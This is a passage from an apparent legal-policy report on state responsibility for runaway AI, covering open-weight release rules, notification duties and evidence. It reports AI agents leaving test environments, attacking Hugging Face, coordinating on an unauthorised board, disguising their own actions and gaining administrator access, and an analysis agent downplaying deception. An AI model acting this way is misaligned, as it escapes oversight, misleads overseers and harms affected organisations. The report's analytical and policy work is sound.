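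A state that objects to an open-weight release before any harm occurs should base its objection on the lack of an impact assessment, which the Court listed among the possible wrongful acts.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They scored an average of 8 points lower on its index of general capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months.

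AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyberattack capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, so it probably overstates how well every model would do against a defended network.

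In October, Epoch AI estimated a cyber gap of six to seven months using GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap widened after July.

Open models that trail closed ones by only months can also be much less capable. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 57% for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview, which came out about two months earlier. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI declined to predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

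Once a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, governments should expect a downloadable model to have it within months, perhaps four to seven if the recent pattern holds. A state that still has no rule on open-weight release by then will have difficulty claiming that it did not foresee the danger.

There is much less evidence on replication by open models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. By then, the best models were passing most of AISI's tasks testing the components of replication. Leading open models can therefore probably do many of those tasks too, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 got out of an AISI test environment, which is the closest thing to direct evidence.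 The model did not try to break into other companies' websites, and getting out of a test environment is only part of what replication would require.

### The case for allowing release

Open-weight models have advantages for the people who use them. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier, adapt it to local needs, and be sure that nobody else will change it. Some safety research, including work at AISI, also requires access to the weights.

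Poorer states may have the most to gain from open-weight release. Contributors to Just Security point out that most governments and universities will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones. With open models, they can adapt what others have built to their own languages and laws.

Open-weight models can save customers a lot of money. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report that found American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also cites lower costs in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). Its members have a commercial interest, but cheaper competition does benefit customers.

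Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive believes that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a well-staffed technology company gains more from a free defensive tool than a hospital with two technicians does.

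These benefits are legally relevant because Article 10 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention lets states consulting about a risky activity weigh its social and economic advantages against the potential harm abroad.

Supporters of release also argue that a ban would achieve little because a developer in another country would publish an equally capable model anyway. This argument is strong if such a model is already public, since another release would add little risk. It is much weaker as a prediction, because every government could use the same excuse, and the ICJ rejected a similar one in the Srebrenica case. The prediction has also become less reliable, since Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

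### What the main states allow

Authorities in the EU, China and elsewhere promote open models, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes them for leaving the risks largely unaddressed. None of the four jurisdictions discussed below has a general rule requiring developers to pass a replication test before publishing weights.

- **China** has backed open models, and Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July 2026. On 16 October, the government proposed new export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would restrict core technology, including weights, for models that use data China classes as important and that either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists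 a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations as well. But open-source exports could get automatic licences. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.
- **The United States** does not license publication. A voluntary White House review covers certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open ones. A contributor to Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but thinks that exempting them from risk review is a mistake. A licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights are protected speech, as Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes.
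- **The European Union** exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties under the AI Act, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risk whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can order a recall, which would reach a hosted service but not a copy on somebody's own server.
- **France** applies the EU rules and is home to Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. In 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict binding rules for general-purpose models. The Commission, not Paris, supervises these models under the Act, but France would probably still have to answer for a dangerous release from its own territory.

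If China licensed releases automatically, without examining them, claimants could challenge its decisions and the state would have no assessments to defend them with. Chinese developers have been more careful than the draft requires, perhaps because they do not know what the final rules will be. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model in August.

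### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below is for models near the frontier, or those that a quick preliminary check flags. A government does not need to examine every model a student uploads.

1. **Test the model that strangers could make from it.** CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place, and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. A regulator deciding on release should have testers remove the safeguards, add tools and further training, and then see how much of the replication process the model completes.
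2. **Compare it with what is already public.** Only models whose weights anyone can download should count, because a developer can still withdraw a closed one. The comparison should include price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that ratio, an agent could make about 45 attempts for the price of one.
3. **Consider something short of full release.** The developer could offer the model as a hosted service first, give the weights to vetted researchers, or publish a smaller version. It could also remove dangerous skills from the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance of cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution.
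4. **Record the reasons.** As the judgment on Costa Rica's road suggests, officials should write the file before the decision. It should contain the test results, the comparison and the likely harm in other countries.
5. **Decide, with a date for review.** The regulator can refuse now and allow the release later, but it cannot do the reverse.

That last point makes a delay worth more than it seems, though not at any price. Suppose a model would bring its users $50 million a month in benefits that they could get only from the weights. A six-month delay would cost them $300 million. Suppose also that the release carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and that more testing would reveal the danger half the time:

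- 0.1% × 50% × $1 trillion = $500 million

The delay is worth it. If the chance of disaster were 0.01%, the delay would save only $50 million on average, and the government should let the release go ahead. These figures are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain, but writing estimates down forces officials to say which ones they believe.

### Two invented models

*Wren* is a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good laptop. In 3,000 test runs without safeguards, it never completed the full replication process and reliably managed only two of the five component tasks. Four public models perform equally well. The regulator should permit the release and keep a short record. The tests cannot rule out that *Wren* would replicate on rare occasions, but refusing would protect almost nobody, because anyone could download one of the other four models.

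*Osprey* has 1.5 trillion parameters. With its safeguards removed, it copied itself to another machine and ran there without human help in 4 of 200 simplified tests. No public model has done this. This puts Osprey above the replication threshold, so the heightened standard of care applies. At that 2% success rate, a million runs would produce about 20,000 successes under test conditions. If real networks stopped all but one in 1,000 of those, about 20 copies would still escape.

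The regulator should refuse Osprey's open-weight release for now. It could let the developer sell access through its own monitored servers and let vetted researchers study the weights on secured machines. Waiting would give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, even if, as the developer may argue, a foreign rival will publish something similar in four months. The rival might also change its mind. If the rival does publish, the regulator should repeat the comparison. Releasing Osprey might then be defensible, unless it is noticeably better or cheaper to run than the rival's model.

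Many models will fall between these two, scoring high on most component tasks but never completing a full run. For them, a period of hosted access before release is usually the sensible choice, because it shows how the model behaves with real users while the developer can still withdraw it.

### When permission is negligent

The government would be negligent if it permitted Osprey's open-weight release without tests, relied on tests run with the safeguards switched on, or ignored a laboratory's own results. It would also be negligent if it had the right results but approved the release only to keep the country's industry ahead. In each case, it would have exposed other states to a danger it knew of or should have known of, when hosted access would have preserved most of the benefit.

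Permitting Wren's release would not be negligent, even if someone later turned the model into a runaway system by a method no informed observer had foreseen. The law also does not require a government to refuse every model that people might misuse. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, but those hackers chose their targets and had other tools. This finding supports testing models for cyber ability before release, but does not by itself show that China should have forbidden the DeepSeek model's release.

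A government that has never adopted a release rule would have a weaker defence for Osprey than for Wren. It could reasonably have left release to developers before any model came close to the threshold. Once a laboratory in its territory reports a result like Osprey's, officials have to decide whether to permit release, and letting the publication date pass amounts to permitting it.

### What the state still owes after release

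A state's duty of due diligence continues after a developer releases the weights. The ICJ held that a breach does not extinguish the underlying obligation, and that ending a wrongful act may require a state to revoke the measure that caused it. Revoking a permit would stop the developer from distributing the model further and might persuade hosting sites to take it down, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

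The state of origin should therefore concentrate on what it can still influence. It can require the developer to investigate reports of runaway behaviour, publish tools that detect the model's copies, and hold back the next version until the cause is clear. It can also order cloud companies in its territory to disconnect copies that are doing harm. It should test the model again when a new technique makes it more capable, because the technique may push it over the threshold without any change to its weights.

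## Notifying, consulting and cooperating after detection

A state that discovers a runaway AI system on its territory has duties to other states from that moment, however careful it was beforehand. It should warn the states at risk, share what it knows, consult them, contain the system and consider offers of help. Customary international law firmly supports only some of these duties.

### The duties in order

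The duty to warn comes from *Corfu Channel*. The ICJ held that Albania should have announced the minefield for the benefit of shipping in general and warned the approaching British warships. Albania might have learned of the mines only the night before, which would have left little time for a general announcement. But a lookout reported the ships at about 1 p.m. and the first explosion came at 2.53 p.m., so the Court thought Albania had nearly two hours in which it could have warned them.

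A state facing runaway AI may need to give both direct and general warnings. If the laboratory's records show which foreign states' networks the agent has entered, the government should contact those states directly. It should also issue a general alert, because the agent may move on to other networks.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) distinguish warnings about risks from warnings about emergencies. Under article 8, a state whose assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad must notify the state at risk and send it the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. Article 17 covers emergencies, which the state must report "without delay", by the fastest means it has. The Commission's 1996 draft also required notification of risks that arise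 or are noticed later. A state should therefore give notice if a laboratory test unexpectedly shows a model replicating itself, even if nothing has escaped.

The government has to give this notice itself. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that information the river commission had received from the companies about the planned mills could not replace notification by Uruguay. The Court was interpreting a river treaty, but the reasoning suits AI, so a laboratory's blog post or call to a victim does not fulfil its government's duty to notify.

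Article 12 requires the states concerned to keep exchanging information while the activity continues, and afterwards for as long as they consider appropriate. Under article 9, any of them can request consultations on preventive measures, and they must agree on a reasonable time frame. Consultation does not give the affected state a veto. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, the tribunal held that France had to take Spain's interests into account in good faith but did not need its consent to divert water. The state of origin should keep trying to stop a runaway agent during consultations.

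In 1983 Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's project on harm from lawful activities, concluded from state practice that a state where a danger arises owes others "a duty to contain that danger", if possible on agreed terms (quoted in Pemmaraju). Under the principles annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), the state of origin must notify promptly after an accident and ensure an appropriate response, with the operator's involvement. The affected states must also take all feasible measures to limit the damage, so a government that receives a warning and leaves its hospitals' computers connected has also failed in its duty.

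The least settled question is whether a state must seek or accept outside help. Article 4 requires states to cooperate in good faith and, as necessary, to seek assistance from international organisations. In its 2016 draft articles on disasters, the Commission proposed that a state must seek outside help if a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity, and may not arbitrarily withhold consent to such help. Those articles are not a treaty, and governments disagreed about whether such a duty exists.

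### Which duties are customary

The best authority on notification and consultation is the ICJ's 2015 judgment on Costa Rica's road. The Court held that if an assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm, due diligence requires the state to notify and consult the potentially affected state in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk. In the 2022 *Silala* case between Chile and Bolivia, the Court found that a broader treaty rule Chile relied on was not customary. That rule requires states to share information on the possible effects of planned measures on a shared river, whether or not the effects are harmful.

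The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion confirmed that states have a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment. The Court linked this duty to the duty to prevent environmental harm because uncoordinated efforts by individual states may not achieve a meaningful result. That reasoning fits an AI system with copies in many countries, though the Court was discussing the environment.

| Duty | Main sources | Status in custom |
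|---|---|---|
| Warn of a known danger | *Corfu Channel*; article 17 | Firm if physical harm is likely; arguable for intrusions that only expose data |
| Notify a risk before approving an activity | Article 8; the 2015 judgment | Firm once an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm; the six-month wait is probably not customary |
| Share information | Article 12; the climate opinion | Fairly firm in principle, but the amount is unsettled |
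| Consult | Article 9; the 2015 judgment | Firm where consultation is needed to choose measures; no duty to agree |
| Contain the source | The duty of prevention; the 2006 principles | Firm |
| Accept help | Article 4; the 2016 draft articles | Weak, though refusing without a reason is evidence of poor care |

Early drafts would have made these duties much weaker. According to Pemmaraju, Quentin-Baxter's outline provided that failure to take a required procedural step would not alone give other states a right of action. Quentin-Baxter's successor proposed deleting that provision, but still thought an affected state could seek redress only if harm followed. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, Argentina won on notification without proving harm to the river.

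### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own. After they ruled that out and the wind direction suggested a Soviet source, they asked Moscow, which at first denied knowing of any accident. At about 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences.

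The delay mattered because some precautions work only if people take them early. Iodine protects the thyroid best if people take it before exposure or within a few hours. Poland began giving its children iodine on 29 April.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary. In the summer after the Chernobyl accident, government experts drafted a binding text in under four weeks. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The Soviet Union signed on the first day. No government brought a claim against it over the accident.

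Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify other states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident under its jurisdiction or control has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could matter for their safety. The notice must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident. The state must then supply the information it has on the cause, the expected development, the release, the weather and the protective measures, and keep this up to date. It must also answer other states' questions promptly. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open at all hours.

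The convention has weaknesses that a treaty on AI would probably share. The state of origin decides whether the accident could matter abroad, the convention sets no deadline in hours, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A companion convention on assistance lets a state ask for help but does not oblige it to.

Notification matters even more for AI in one respect, because a victim may be unable to identify the state of origin and so not know whom to ask. Sweden could detect the radiation and work out roughly where it came from, whereas Hugging Face knew in July 2026 that agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

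### The clock in the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, set deadlines, unlike the nuclear convention. A state must be able to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours of learning about it. If the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

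This amounts to about 72 hours, so the Soviet announcement would have been just in time. That is slow for AI, because a runaway system acting at the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would take more than 10,000 actions in 72 hours. The period also starts only when the government knows of the event, so a government that hears nothing from its hospitals never misses the deadline. The rule on unofficial reports partly solves this and is probably the feature most worth copying for AI, because victims and journalists may know of an incident before the state of origin does.

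### When the company knows first

A government has no staff inside a private AI laboratory, so it can reliably warn other states of runaway behavior only if its law requires companies to report it. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl plant, so officials could learn of the explosion from their own staff.

Even the company may not know that its AI agent has escaped. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover what their agents had done, and Australia also received late notice of the Medicare portal intrusion. A reporting law should therefore require companies to look for escapes as well as report the ones they find.

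The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents but cannot make reporting compulsory. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what shape their work on AI would take.

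The rules that do exist have very different deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the company learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
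| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the company discovers the incident | The state's emergency services office; in urgent cases, any suitable authority |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the company determines that an incident occurred | A state office |

New York's deadline is the shortest for most incidents, but the more important difference is which incidents each law covers. California's law covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. An intrusion like the one in July, in which nobody was hurt, would probably not qualify. New York's amended law uses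 broadly similar terms. The EU Code would cover such an intrusion if the breach was serious, but it applies only to companies that signed it. Other providers of the most powerful models must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

HSF Kramer points out that the EU's network security rules require victims of an attack to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, whether a person or an AI system carried out the attack. Companies can evidently meet a 24-hour deadline when the first report is allowed to be incomplete.

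A company's incident report to a domestic authority still has to reach other governments. California's officials may pass a report to the federal government, but the law does not oblige them to. In the EU, a French laboratory would report to officials in Brussels, but France would have the duty under customary international law to warn other states. California and the EU both need a standing instruction to forward reports to the people who can contact other governments. Otherwise, the company's 15 days to report and the officials' own delays would together far exceed what "without delay" allows.

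### Channels that exist

Since May 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contact points for computer security incidents, and more than a hundred states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert. A state that traces an AI agent to another country can use the directory to find the right official quickly. Participation is voluntary and the directory was not designed for AI, but using it requires no new agreement, and it is the best channel for sending a warning today.

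The United States and China also announced a "bilateral communication channel" after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York earlier that week, on 20 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House refers to "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", its name for AI) and China's State Council to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident or sets a deadline.

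By mid-November, the line still seemed unfinished. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries were establishing it, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called it a proposal. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main AI result Bessent described was an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

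A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that neither country's leading companies currently provide the information the line would carry. China's government has more authority over its companies than the US government has over its own, but several agencies share the supervision. An adviser should count the line as a promise to cooperate, and not advise a state to rely on it until a test message has gone through.

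A direct line between two capitals would not help other countries. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His call creates no obligation, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit did not aim to adopt a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

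Many governments could do little with a warning. Mediafax cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Any framework would therefore have to provide technical help as well as alerts. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries had suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage the risks.

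### Why states stay silent

The most defensible reasons for withholding information are that a full account of how an agent got into a network could help criminals repeat the attack, and that the agent may belong to an intelligence service. Article 14 of the 2001 articles lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but the state must still provide as much as it can. A government can usually tell another which computers to disconnect without explaining how the agent reached them. It can also share the technical details with the other state's response team before publishing anything.

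Governments also fear that a warning will be treated as an admission of responsibility. The risk is real, because a notice establishes when the state knew of the incident. But this does little harm to a state that took reasonable care, and a careless state makes its position worse by hiding the incident, because it then also fails to warn others and lets the damage grow. A state can report the facts in its notice and say that it is not admitting responsibility.

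Officials also worry about panic. Kyiv held its May Day parade five days after the Chernobyl explosion. But a warning can be confidential at first. Under the health regulations, the WHO generally keeps a state's initial report confidential until certain conditions are met, such as a finding that the event is an international emergency.

Probably the hardest fear to address is that other countries will punish a state for reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reports an escaped AI agent might likewise see other states block its companies' services. States could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance to limit such measures to what containment requires and to count a prompt report in the reporting state's favour.

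### A model notification

The time limits in the table below are adapted from deadlines that companies or governments already accept elsewhere, and the two-hour limit comes from the interval in *Corfu Channel*. International law does not set these limits.

| Deadline | Sender and addressee | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| At once if lives are at risk; otherwise within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | The company to its government's duty officer | What the agent did, where it is running, and what the company has shut down |
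| Within 2 hours of learning of harm in progress; otherwise within 24 hours | The government to the UN directory contacts and foreign ministries of the states at risk, including any state that hosts the servers | The first warning, even if the cause is unknown |
| The same day, if the agent's next targets are unknown | The government to all states in the directory | A general alert with signs by which technicians can recognise the agent |
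| 72 hours after the first warning | The government to the same states | The likely cause, any copies found, measures taken, answers to questions and an offer to consult |
| Weekly, and whenever the danger changes | The government to the same states | Progress on containment, and requests for help |
| 60 days after the incident ends | The government to the same states, with a public version | A final account, including what would have prevented the incident |

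Suppose that the company in state A had noticed for itself that its agent was inside the hospital in state E. A's first warning could read:

> The Government of A warns the Government of E that an AI agent run by a company in A has entered computers at a hospital in E without authority. The company discovered this at 07:10 UTC on 4 March, cut off the agent's access to the model at 07:30 and told us at 07:40. The agent may have disabled patient records, and we do not yet know whether it copied itself or entered other networks in E. It is working from rented servers in D, and we have warned D and asked it to disconnect them. We ask you to disconnect the hospital computers listed in the annex, keep their records and check that patients are safe. The annex also lists the addresses the agent used. Our duty officer will answer questions at any hour, and our technicians can assist the hospital if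 you agree. We propose consultations today on further measures, and we will report again by 09:00 UTC on 5 March, or sooner if we find another target. This notice states the facts as we know them and does not admit legal responsibility.

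## Proving breach and causation

An affected state that wants compensation has to trace the AI system to another state, prove that the other state took too little care, and show that this caused its losses. Others hold most of the evidence. A prompt notice from the state of origin would establish where the system came from, but that state may keep quiet or may not know that the system is its own.

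### Tracing a system to a state

Investigators usually have to work backwards from the victim. In the hospital example, E's technicians can find the addresses the agent used in the hospital's records. These lead to the rented servers in D, where the hosting company knows who paid for them. The customer's account leads to C, and the supplier of the model leads to A. Each step crosses a border and needs help from a government that may later be the respondent. Companies routinely delete logs, so E's first message to each government should ask it to have the records preserved.

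| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's records | The hospital in E | What the agent did, when, and from which addresses | The trail ends at the rented server |
| Hosting records | The hosting company in D | Who rented the server | The customer may have used a false name or a stolen account |
| Developer's transcripts | The company in A, perhaps on machines in B | Which model acted, and on what instructions | The company decides who sees them, unless a law compels it |
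| Model fingerprint | Anyone with samples and a model to compare them with | Which model probably produced the samples | It does not identify the person who ran the model |
| Regulator's files | A's government | What officials knew and did | The government may call them secret |

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a system's output, such as habits of wording or code, that an expert can compare with the output of known models. It is weak evidence against a state if the model is open-weight, because anyone could have downloaded it. It also helps little if nobody outside the company has access to the model. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, so Hugging Face had nothing to compare their output with.

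Hugging Face had good records of its own. Its staff followed the agent's movements closely enough to conclude, in a technical post-mortem described by Fortune (2026), that it was exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". They still could not tell whose agent it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk, OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

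### The Hugging Face reports as evidence

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own. The two reports ran to 37 and 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They are the best available example of how investigators can reconstruct a runaway system's behaviour.

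The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left on an unauthorised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To check that their records were complete, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and from this estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

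A respondent's lawyers would still find plenty to attack:

- **Selection.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. It supplied a broader set of 1,196 after the investigators pointed out that the first one was incomplete.
- **Scope.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training, which matter most to whether anyone should have foreseen the attack.
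- **Editing.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.
- **Altered records.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own actions. The cases that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But agents also gained administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages only afterwards, so the investigators could not rule out deletions.
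- **Analysis by AI.** The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and one of them played down an act that the investigators considered plainly deceptive.

In *Armed Activities* (2022), which set the reparations Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo after a war, the ICJ repeated that the value of a report depends on its source, how it was produced, and its quality, for example whether it contains statements against interest. The work of Wijk and her colleagues would be strong on source, since they took no payment (though they accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models). It would be weaker on process, because OpenAI supplied the data. Its agreement with OpenAI's own report is also limited corroboration, since both rest on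 OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's logs are more valuable, because OpenAI never controlled them. If those logs match OpenAI's transcripts, a tribunal could be fairly confident about what happened.

OpenAI's admissions would also carry weight, since a company has little reason to invent its own negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The Court gives particular attention to evidence in which a state's representative acknowledges unfavourable facts, but OpenAI does not represent the United States, so its statements would not count as admissions by the government.

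None of this proves that a government was careless. The investigators examined what the agents did, but a claim against a state also depends on what officials knew, asked and ordered. METR has since called for deeper investigations into why such incidents happen. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader suggested that the law should require companies to accept independent investigators after serious incidents, with the access that American transport accident investigators have.

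A government that set up such an inquiry would create evidence that a claimant could use against it. Uganda set up a judicial commission on the plunder of Congolese resources, and the ICJ relied on that commission's report in finding against Uganda.

### The burden of proof and inference

In general, the party that alleges a fact has to prove it. This rule can also help claimants. A claimant has to prove that the risk was foreseeable, but a government that claims to have inspected a laboratory has to prove that it did. In the dispute over Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess environmental impact, after it failed to produce evidence of the preliminary assessment it relied on.

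In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, but it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence" because a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents a foreign victim from obtaining direct proof. The inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and the Court gave them the most weight when they rested on a series of linked facts that led to a single conclusion.

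The Soviet judge, Krylov, doubted that a court could hold one state responsible to another on indirect evidence at all (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*). The majority did require more certainty for grave accusations. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen sailors loading mines onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court did not think this proved that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia. A claimant in an AI case should therefore allege careless supervision, and allege deliberate release only if it has strong proof.

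The Srebrenica case is a good model for proving a lack of care. Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had influence over the killers and must have seen a serious risk. Much of the evidence came from outsiders. The European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had raised his concern about the people of Srebrenica with President Milošević in Belgrade on 14 July 1995. An American general testified that Milošević later told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this", though Milošević denied saying so. The International Court of Justice then noted that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to prevent the massacre. Bosnia still formally had the burden of proof, but by that stage Serbia needed to answer its case and could not.

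E could build its case against A in the same way. It would prove that A had authority over the company and that the danger was public knowledge, then ask what A had done. A dated warning through the UN directory of contact points would serve the same purpose as Bildt's visit did for Bosnia.

### When the system runs in many states

Inference works less well when an agent's route crosses several countries, because the same facts then support several conclusions. The Court could conclude that Albania must have known because the minelayers had to pass within about 500 metres of its coast. If an agent attacks E from servers in D, it may have come from the laboratory in A, from weights stolen in B, from a customer in C, or from a copy anyone could download. No government controls all the places where the proof might be.

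E also cannot treat missing records as proof. In *Armed Activities*, the ICJ repeated that it may not presume that unavailable evidence would have supported one side. But it accepted that the burden of proof may be more flexible if the respondent is better placed to establish certain facts.

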